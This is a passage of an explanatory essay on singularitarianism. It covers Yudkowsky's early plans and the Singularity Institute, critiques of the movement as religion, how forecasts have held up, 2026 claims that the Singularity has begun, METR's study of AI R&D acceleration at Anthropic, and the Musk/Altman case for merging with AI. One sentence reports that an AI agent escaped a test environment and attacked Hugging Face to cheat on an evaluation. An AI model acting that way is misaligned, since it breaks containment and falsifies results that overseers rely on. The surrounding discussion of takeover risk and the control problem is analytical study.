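| 1988 | Extropians | Max More | Long life, uploading and free markets |
| 1998 | World Transhumanist Association (Humanity+ from 2009) | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce | Winning transhumanism a serious hearing |
| 2000 | SL4 mailing list | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Discussing superhuman AI and its risks |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute (Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2013) | Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins | Building superhuman AI, later making it safe |
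| 2006 | Singularity Summit | Singularity Institute | Yearly public talks |
| 2008 | Singularity University | Ray Kurzweil, Peter Diamandis | Teaching entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies |

### What a singularitarian had to do

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined "singularitarian", which had meant anyone who promoted the idea that technology would cause a singularity. He wanted to keep the word for people who thought that creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and who worked towards it. He graded their effort: 25 per cent for helping when a chance came up, 50 per cent for looking for chances, and 80 per cent for making plans to create them.

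Two of his other requirements were meant to keep out people he expected to hijack the idea. Under "Ultratechnology", the Singularity had to be a natural event that people cause with machines. "If you do something by pressing a button, it's technology," he wrote, whereas chanting a spell is magic. Members could privately believe that the Singularity would trigger Armageddon, as long as they kept that belief out of the engineering. Under "Globalism", members had to be willing to share the fate of the majority, which excluded anyone who wanted a Singularity but planned to become the first upload and leave everyone else behind.

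The remaining principles were majority opinions that a member could reject. One was the hope of endless growth for every human being. Another was independence, meaning that if all the other singularitarians died, the last one would carry on alone. Members were also not to seek bans on technologies they feared. Yudkowsky compared seeking such bans to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

By this standard, expecting the Singularity did not make someone a singularitarian. Vinge, who expected it but doubted that it would be good, wouldn't have qualified, while someone who thought it unlikely but worked for it would have. Kurzweil's 2005 book used the word far more loosely, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose author has the word on his business card, uses it for a set of views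 about the possible arrival of human-level AI.

Yudkowsky also argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible, because somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and an intelligence could at least have a conscience. He even thought that if superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, a "Shiva-Singularity" might be a goal that all humanity could share, because dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. The philosopher Émile Torres has since accused much of the movement of accepting human extinction, and at least in this case, Yudkowsky's own writing supports the accusation.

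### A plan to hurry

On the same day, 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) published *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for building superhuman AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He set these dates as deadlines rather than forecasts because he feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would lead to a war that left the Earth lifeless. He wanted a superhuman mind to exist first so that it could prevent such a war.

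The plan was to build a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a person but be able to redesign itself, as in Good's loop. Like Engelbart, Yudkowsky wanted to begin with tools for programmers. An AI that helped debug code would cut the cost of software, companies would adopt it for profit, and an industry would grow around it. Volunteers would improve the shared core, as they had with the Linux operating system. Finally, the singularitarians would run the "Last Program" on supercomputers rented from suppliers who believed in the project or would "turn a blind eye".

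Yudkowsky wanted a nonprofit institute to organise the work and hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for it. If governments tried to regulate AI, he thought the singularitarians should oppose the rules or evade them, if necessary by moving to Australia or China. Once the institute existed, he declared much of the plan obsolete, because he now thought a small private team might be able to build the seed AI by itself.

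Winning a race against nanotechnology would help only if the AI were safer than the war. Yudkowsky's confidence about this went back to an argument from 1997, which he reconstructed and rejected eleven years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Suppose that life has a meaning with probability *p*. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. Let *B* be the value of building a superintelligence if life does have a meaning, and *N* the value of not building one. The expected advantage of building is then

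*p*(*B* − *N*) + (1 − *p*)(0 − 0) = *p*(*B* − *N*)

Yudkowsky argued that people can ignore the possibility that life is meaningless and act as if it has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so he concluded that people should build a superintelligence to find it for them.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show whether *B* is larger than *N*. Yudkowsky had assumed it was, because he thought any mind that discovered what was right would feel bound to do it. If a machine can know what is right and pursue something else, *B* may be far smaller than *N*.

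### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky's writings show the assumption weakening. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he still thought that a superintelligent mind would probably be "super-ethical", but he added that the invention of Friendly AI had complicated matters. Two months later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as getting AI systems that can make real-world plans to benefit people and not harm them. It excluded safeguards that relied on the AI being limited or believing something false, because they would fail as the AI improved.

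Yudkowsky also considered an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do so. He argued that everyone who hears this story knows the AI's behaviour is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement might not need crude rules. But an AI could understand that judgement perfectly and still not act on it, so most of the document deals with how to design an AI's goals.

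He still opposed slowing down. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had proposed in *Wired* that the world give up research on genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI, because their products might copy themselves out of control. The policy section of *Creating Friendly AI* lists both regulation and such "relinquishment" as harmful. Other transhumanists took the danger seriously but didn't accept Joy's remedy. Bostrom published an analysis of possible human extinction the following year and later set up a research programme on global catastrophes at Oxford, according to Hughes.

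Yudkowsky himself reversed his position in late 2002, while working on a science-fiction story about a device that forces a particular outcome without thinking. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he described comparing the device with natural selection and human intelligence. He saw all three as optimisation processes, each of which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". That region need not be a good one. A machine with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a way of scoring those outcomes, will steer towards whatever scores highest.

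When he applied this to his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. A machine that has yet to learn its final purpose can always prepare by collecting things useful for any purpose, including the matter that people are made of.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he then knew he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". He had long accepted that nanotechnology might destroy humanity, but had never really believed that the Singularity itself could go wrong. He wrote these essays six years later and admitted that he was unsure in what order things had happened. The Singularity Institute's stated missions do support the general direction of his account. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its mission until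 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. By 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, support a research community, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in building powerful AI sooner without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome.

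The answer is sound advice for any one project, but it doesn't refute Legg's prediction. If careless projects can win, one careful project that stops doesn't make the world safe. Vinge made the same argument about competition, and the obvious solution is to stop every project. Yudkowsky has since accepted that conclusion, and by 2023 he was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development, which the principles he wrote in 2000 would have discouraged.

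### Summits and sponsors

The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and it did attract millionaires. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. He joined its board of advisers in February 2006, and the first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford that May. In 2010 Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match a further $125,000. The following year Tallinn discussed the institute's work with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. According to the timeline, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined their first phone call.

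The two sides shared people as well as an audience. Kurzweil advised the institute, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel advised both it and Singularity University, as Goertzel (2010) explained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2007. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both spoke at the last Summit the institute ran, in October 2012.

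Singularity University had richer sponsors, including Google, and occupied part of a NASA research centre in California. Hughes reported that entrepreneurs paid tens of thousands of dollars to attend and spent part of their time meeting investors. Diamandis, who founded the university with Kurzweil, argued in a 2012 book that technology was making the world steadily better and that the poor would soon share the benefits.

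In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. Market research had also suggested that researchers would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and said the mission was unchanged. The institute had already turned to safety ten years earlier.

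### What they disagreed about

Outsiders often missed the difference. The science journalist John Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he wrongly took him for a disciple of Kurzweil. Singularitarians were well aware of the difference. When Kurzweil announced Singularity University, Michael Anissimov, who had run the institute's advocacy, complained that people were using one word for three different ideas. Futurismic reported that he felt closer to the schools that treat superintelligence as a distinct milestone than to Kurzweil's accelerating change.

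The practical disagreement was over whether superhuman AI would arrive before people could merge with machines. In Kurzweil's vision, as Reason (2007) put it, "AIs don't take over the world", because people and machines improve together until nobody can separate them. Yudkowsky thought that building an AI was easier than enhancing a brain. If he was right, a separate superhuman AI would arrive before anyone could merge with it, and whether people ever got the chance would depend on the AI's goals. Merging could then not help solve the safety problem, though it might become possible once the problem was solved.

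He did not object to enhancement itself. In a December 2002 message, which a reader quoted in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he offered his ideas for raising human intelligence to anybody with at least $100 million a year and a way around the legal problems with the American drug regulator. He wrote that nobody was paying enough attention while computers kept improving. He and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the idea in the 2020s.

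Goertzel rejected the institute's position, but he did not share Kurzweil's faith that progress would follow smooth curves. As he reconstructed the "Scary Idea", an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very suddenly. The result would probably be a mind with values too far from ours to keep people around, because most possible minds have such values. He granted that the argument made sense for anyone who accepted its premises, but he did not accept them.

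The second step is the weaker one. Most possible minds may well be indifferent to people, but engineers don't pick a mind at random, and a system that learns from human examples starts closer to human values than a random one would. Counting possible minds can't show how much closer. The conclusion also depends on both steps. If each has a probability of 80 per cent, the two together have only 64 per cent, which falls short of the "highly likely" in Goertzel's summary of the idea. But even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone would make a project indefensible, so the case for safety research doesn't require a risk as high as the Scary Idea claims.

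Sympathetic critics also had doubts. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the argument had always seemed to be "skipping important steps", though for a long time he had wondered whether he didn't understand it well enough.

### Was it a religion?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a pattern he found in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe it in four parts:

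1. Reality has two sides, mind and body, which correspond to software and hardware or to machines and biology.
2. People feel alienated in the present world, because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die.
3. A glorious new world of computation will put an end to this.
4. People will live in that world in a new form, by uploading their minds.

Geraci argues that Moravec and Kurzweil took this structure from Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation. In their timetable, technology first creates a paradise on Earth and later displaces biological life, much as the thousand-year reign of Jesus in Revelation comes before the end of the old world.

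The thesis fits its two main subjects well. Moravec's patient abandons a dying body and wakes in a new one, and in Kurzweil's sixth epoch the whole universe wakes up. Some Extropians also used their texts devotionally. On the Extropians' list in October 2000, Elaine Walker praised an old version of the group's principles as "easy to remember and to chant".

The comparison with an apocalypse fits the safety side less well, because in an apocalypse the faithful are sure to win in the end. Yudkowsky believed something close to that when he thought the Singularity could not go wrong, but he gave up that belief in 2002.

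Hughes sees a different religious pattern in the institute, a "messianic" version of the movement in which a small, almost monastic group tries to build a machine that will save humanity. He considers this magical thinking. But he is mainly interested in the politics, and argues that libertarians like the Singularity because it seems to arrive on its own, without government help. Yudkowsky agreed at least about the libertarian origins, writing in the *Principles* that his movement had grown out of "transhumanist anarchocapitalism".

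In Hughes's surveys of the World Transhumanist Association between 2003 and 2007, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. He says that libertarians and singularitarians nevertheless campaigned to take over its board in 2009, pushed out the left, and went on to dominate the movement with Thiel's money. Hughes is not a neutral witness, because he belonged to the left wing and had founded an institute with Bostrom in 2005 that became its main organisation. Thiel's money may explain the growth of Yudkowsky's institute but not its opinions, since Yudkowsky was already arguing against regulation in 2000, five years before Thiel's first matching offer.

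Hughes's charge that singularitarians leave no role for human choice applies mainly to Kurzweil, who says that the trends he describes continued through wars and depressions. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote in 2000 that singularitarians worked for the Singularity because it was not "destiny", meaning something that would happen whatever people did.

Most singularitarians angrily reject the comparison with religion. Hughes quotes a reply from Wikipedia, presumably written by one of them, that admits some likeness to the Rapture, the Christian belief that Jesus will carry believers up to heaven, but argues that people cause the Singularity, its outcome is uncertain, insiders have no special privileges, and the belief rests on evidence. The point about insiders is doubtful. Moravec warned that humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth" might be eaten, and Hughes says most singularitarians expected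 to be among the lucky ones who merged. Yudkowsky's rule about sharing everyone's fate was meant to exclude that attitude, which suggests it was common enough to worry him.

A better reply is that a claim can resemble a religious belief and still be true. People prayed for cures long before doctors had any, but that was no reason to doubt that penicillin worked. The Mormon Transhumanist Association treats the Singularity as a parallel to its own prophecies, while about two-thirds of the transhumanists surveyed in 2007 were atheists, agnostics or otherwise secular. Both groups can accept the same forecast, and their religious views don't affect whether it is true.

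The resemblance does affect how much weight to give the believers' confidence. People who badly want to escape death may accept weak evidence for a forecast that promises it within their lifetimes, so their numbers and sincerity count for little. The same is true of people who find it exciting to live just before the end of the world. The resemblance does not weaken Kurzweil's price curves or Yudkowsky's argument about optimisation, because anyone can check them without sharing Kurzweil's or Yudkowsky's hopes or fears.

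## How have the forecasts held up, and has the Singularity begun?

Some of the dates that early writers gave for superhuman machines have passed, and the rest fall within the next twenty years. On the whole, these writers forecast computing power well and changes to the human body badly. In 2026 several technology executives announced that the Singularity had begun. By then, AI was speeding up AI research and had transformed mathematics, but nobody had shown that this had led to runaway progress, and the wider economy was growing at an ordinary pace.

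### The dated forecasts

| Forecaster | What would arrive | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer with the power of a brain | About 2010 | Early |
| Moravec, 1988 | A personal computer with the same power | About 2030 | Early |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
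| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open, and partly met |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Moravec's forecast held up best. In 2002 a Japanese supercomputer, the Earth Simulator, passed the ten trillion operations per second he thought a brain needs, and graphics cards for home computers did so in the late 2010s. But his estimate could still be wrong, because neither machine could think like a person. Vinge had expected such a delay. He wrote that the software would probably involve "lots of false starts", so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

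The choice of estimate for the brain's computing speed can move even a hardware forecast by decades. The economist William Nordhaus put the brain at 10¹⁸ calculations per second, 100,000 times Moravec's figure. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2017. The first one did so in 2022. His forecast was too early mainly because his starting figure for the fastest machine of 2015 was ten times too high.

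In the abstract of his essay, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. His more careful forecast has four years left. He also listed signs that would appear beforehand: machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. These signs are hard to assess because people could have claimed to see both in most decades since 1993. He gave a more precise sign that his forecast was failing, a levelling-off of hardware progress in the early 2000s, and it did not appear. Nordhaus found that individual chips may have improved more slowly after about 2005, but that running many in parallel seemed to make up for it.

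Whether Kurzweil's 2029 forecast holds up depends on how hard the Turing test is. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who had five minutes to compare a person with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the program as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor over the 2029 date requires a much harder test, in which each judge has two hours to question each candidate.

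### Why Kurzweil's score depends on who marks it

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86 per cent.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers on the forum LessWrong to grade the same forecasts, and they judged roughly half right and half wrong. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts for 2019, which he split into 105 statements. The 34 volunteers who returned grades judged more than half of the statements plainly false.

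Kurzweil graded his own predictions and was generous about timing, counting some as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true a year or two late. The wording also left room for disagreement. He had predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. The software existed and worked fairly well, but nearly everyone still typed. Graders who look at whether a technology was available will give Kurzweil far more credit than those who look at whether people used it.

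The lower score for 2019 is less surprising, because many of the products of 2009 were already in laboratories in 1999, while those of 2019 depended on inventions nobody had made yet. Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions also now look more early than wrong. He expected that by 2019 software would do most teaching and people would be starting to have relationships with artificial personalities. Millions of people now use chatbots as tutors or companions.

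His forecasts about the body have not caught up. He expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by 2019, but the American figure that year was about 79. The Australian economist John Quiggin had noticed the difference in a 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*, which he reposted in October 2026. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) argued that recent decades of biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill. He found even less progress in the atom-by-atom nanotechnology that Drexler had promoted. He added that this was easy to miss because chip makers had begun to measure their components in nanometres, which let people call ordinary electronics "nanotechnology". A lenient marker could therefore score a nanotechnology forecast as correct even if no nanobots existed.

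An overall accuracy percentage is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust Kurzweil. He had decades of price data to support his forecasts about computers but nothing similar for ageing or nanobots, and the merger he predicts requires progress in both.

### Who says it has begun

In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in a letter that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January and that they had run the company on that basis since. Primack and Lawler (2026) broke the news of the letter in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. Others made similar announcements that year, and Kahn (2026) collected several in *Welcome to the singularity*.

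| Who | When in 2026 | What they meant | Closest of the three meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January and July | Left undefined | Unclear |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July | A gradual change that leads to superintelligence | Accelerating change |
| Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | August | A sharp turn in long-run trends | Accelerating change |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up | Accelerating change, nearing an event horizon |

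Altman said on a podcast that "this is the moment". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman had argued in a 2025 essay that the transformation would be gentle, with each new ability soon becoming routine. Musk made his July remark in reply to a post about recent AI advances. In one of these, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity only "in the foothills of the singularity".

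The Collisons' definition is the furthest from Vinge's. Their example of a turn in a long-run trend was a marked rise in the rate at which people start companies, according to the Taiwanese news report *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略* (林, 2026). Vinge had considered fast progress without superhuman minds and refused to call it the Singularity. He thought it would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Clark quoted Vinge in support of his own definition, but Clark's definition also leaves out superhuman minds, which Vinge called the essence of the idea.

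The people making these announcements also stand to benefit from them. Musk, Altman and Clark all help to run AI companies, and the Taiwanese report cites a suggestion that Stripe was looking for a reason not to go public. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, is a more credible source. He described his position as that of a 2006 sceptic who had kept up with the evidence. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes his view that the Singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloads his own dishwasher. Aaronson says the past few weeks' news would have looked like the beginning of an AI Singularity to someone twenty years ago.

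The test is useful for answering people who raise their standards each time a machine meets them. But it measures how surprised an earlier observer would be, and a surprising change can later level off. The result also depends on which news the observer receives, because a reader in 2006 who was sent only traffic reports and hospital waiting times would have noticed very little change.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, rejected the claim for a different reason. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas the agent that attacked Hugging Face was pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down. His standard is stricter than Vinge's, since two of Vinge's four routes involve people using computers and don't require an independent machine.

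### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to see whether Good's feedback loop had started. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

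The public part of the case rests on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

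The best estimate is that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year, but the low end of the range implies almost no change. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) conceded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in the spring and an otherwise unchanged pace.

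METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, worked out what the doubling implies for Anthropic's researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

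1. A model improves because its makers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Suppose that both used to contribute equally. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra's own range is two to three times.
2. Finding methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers is unchanged, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Researchers must then do four to nine times as much.
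3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the figure keeps rising. Cotra guesses that it is now about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain, which fits, although people judge their own productivity poorly. The third step is the effect Bloom and his colleagues found in the chip industry, where keeping up a steady pace of progress required ever more research effort.

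METR's estimate is good evidence for the modest version of the intelligence explosion, in which improved AI helps to make further improvements. It can't establish the strong version, a runaway loop, because one doubling of the pace could be the start of such a loop or a single gain from a better tool. If Anthropic stays at twice the old pace, the next three years will bring as much progress as six years did before. If the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles each year, they will bring as much as fourteen. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year.

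Such an extrapolation would fail if slow experiments or a shortage of computing power held the researchers back. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed that analysis as well, so the public cannot check the most important part of the forecast.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI has doubled progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for doubled progress, based on what it expected of future models.

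### Mathematics

Clark's meaning of the Singularity fits mathematics best. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on more than 370 open problems. It withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45 per cent came with proofs a computer could check.

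Kahn found some mathematicians grieving and questioning the point of continuing. Others expected to spend months or years working out what the proofs meant. That is close to what Clark described, since the machine produced results faster than people could understand them. Aaronson no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

The model still failed on most of the problems it tried. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given it about 4,000, so it made progress on fewer than one in ten. But human mathematicians had not solved these problems either, and the model usually worked from a single prompt.

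Vinge's argument about faster minds should also apply to mathematics sooner than to other sciences, because a mathematician can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. Success in mathematics therefore supports his account of why machines would speed up progress, but it is weak evidence of how soon medicine or manufacturing will follow.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for the Singularity in the whole economy and defined it as growth above 20 per cent a year. An economy growing that fast doubles in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

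He argued that cheap computing can't produce such growth by itself, because people "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace other things, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, buyers respond to falling computer prices by spending a growing share of their money on computing, and the fast-improving part of the economy comes to dominate. If it is below one, that share shrinks, and overall growth slows towards the rate of the slowest-improving activities, such as cutting hair.

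In Nordhaus's simulation, information technology improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth stays unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. Nordhaus looked for early signs of this pattern in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2014.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What he found | Result |
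|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | A slight shift the other way | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | An average of 1.3 per cent a year since 1949, with no acceleration | Negative |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | A fall of 1.5 per cent a year in the 1990s, then 0.5 per cent | Negative |
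| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information makes up more of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8 per cent in 1960 to 6.4 per cent in 2012, but computers had slipped since 1990 | Positive |
| Wages rise faster | Growth of 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s, then 1.1 per cent | Negative |

Even the two positive trends would take about a century or more to reach the level at which growth takes off in Nordhaus's model. Some economists replied that official statistics miss the value of free online services. Nordhaus estimated that counting the time people spent on them would add only about 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

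The tests describe the economy before modern AI better than they forecast what AI will do. Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. METR found that the rate of innovation in AI did change, a change the model leaves out. Straight-line projections are also a poor guide to a process that is supposed to curve upwards, as in the simulation, where little happens for most of the 70 years.

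Still, the economy has not come near his threshold. American output grew by about 2 per cent in 2025. Kahn reports faster growth in Stripe's own figures for 2026. The number of companies formed through its Atlas service more than doubled, new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent, and the typical new customer earned 50 per cent more than its counterpart a year earlier. But these figures also reflect Stripe's success in winning customers. The Nasdaq Economic Institute analysed census data and found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. AI may well have made it easier to start a business alone, but the number of firms can rise without a rise in output.

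### The case for a longer wait

Quiggin gave his October post the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Most of the post dates from 2005, so it can't answer the evidence of 2026, but one of its arguments still holds up. Quiggin argued that people who work with computers wrongly assume everything moves as fast as their own field. His example was Kurzweil's book, which took six weeks to reach him in Australia by post, as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship, although he could download shelves of other books in minutes.

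In November, Quiggin (2026) updated the argument in terms close to Nordhaus's. *The singularity and the knife-edge* asks whether demand for computing grows faster or more slowly than its price falls. For decades the two have nearly balanced, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. Small departures from that balance have large effects over time. If the price halves ten times and demand rises by 1.25 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price, total spending on computing grows almost sixfold. If demand rises by only 0.75 per cent, spending shrinks by more than four-fifths.

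Quiggin thinks AI could take over the economy if superintelligent agents are developed. Otherwise, he thinks it may transform coding and mathematics, leave many other fields largely unaffected, and lose investors most of their money. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but says nobody can be sure. He therefore accepts much of what Aaronson sees but disagrees about how far the changes will spread.

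The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further and calls forecasts of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless. She argues that nobody can specify the steps by which a machine would build a smarter one, because anybody who could would already have built it. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, rightly replies that her argument would rule out forecasting any invention before somebody had made it. AI developers also regularly train systems whose abilities they couldn't have programmed step by step. Her objection is stronger against precise dates than against the possibility of smarter-than-human AI.

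The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) doubts that the timing of an intelligence explosion should dominate debates about safety. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he also points to a September article by Ramez Naam arguing that no explosion is imminent.

On 27 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040. These estimates made him one of the more cautious people in the debate in 2026, though 2040 is still five years earlier than Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

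## Why do some AI company leaders say people must merge with AI, and does the argument hold?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who helped to found OpenAI in 2015, both expected machines to become more intelligent than people and concluded that people should merge with them. Each has since helped to found a company that develops brain–computer interfaces. Musk thinks people exchange information with computers too slowly to keep AI tied to human wishes. Altman argued in 2017 that two intelligent species would fight over which should dominate. A faster link between brains and computers would probably help healthy people much less than Musk expects, because difficult work consists mostly of thinking. It could also give an AI more influence over its user without increasing the user's control over the AI.

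### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, according to Vance's *LIFE* magazine cover story, *The Merge*. In February 2017 he told a conference in Dubai that a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", as *Cyborg Future?* reported. The control problem is how to stop a superintelligent machine from acting against people, and the usefulness problem is what people would have left to contribute. In the same speech, which Fortune (2017) also covered, he said that merging was "mostly about bandwidth", the speed of the connection to the brain, especially for output.

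Musk gave a fuller version to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it that April in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. It has four steps:

1. AI will far surpass human intelligence, and nobody is going to stop its development.
2. People send information to computers very slowly. On a phone, they do it with two thumbs.
3. An AI that receives so little guidance will go its own way, and the more separate it is, "the more likely it is to turn on us".
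4. With a fast enough link, the AI would no longer be separate. It would become a third layer of the mind, above the limbic system, which Musk associates with basic drives, and the cortex, which thinks and plans.

Musk wanted everyone to have access to this third layer, so that billions of enhanced people would make decisions together and nobody could use AI to rule the rest. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that he called this the "democratization of intelligence". He had considered genetic enhancement but thought it too slow, because a child takes twenty years to grow up. He guessed that people without disabilities could use implants in eight to ten years, and he did not want superintelligence to arrive long before then.

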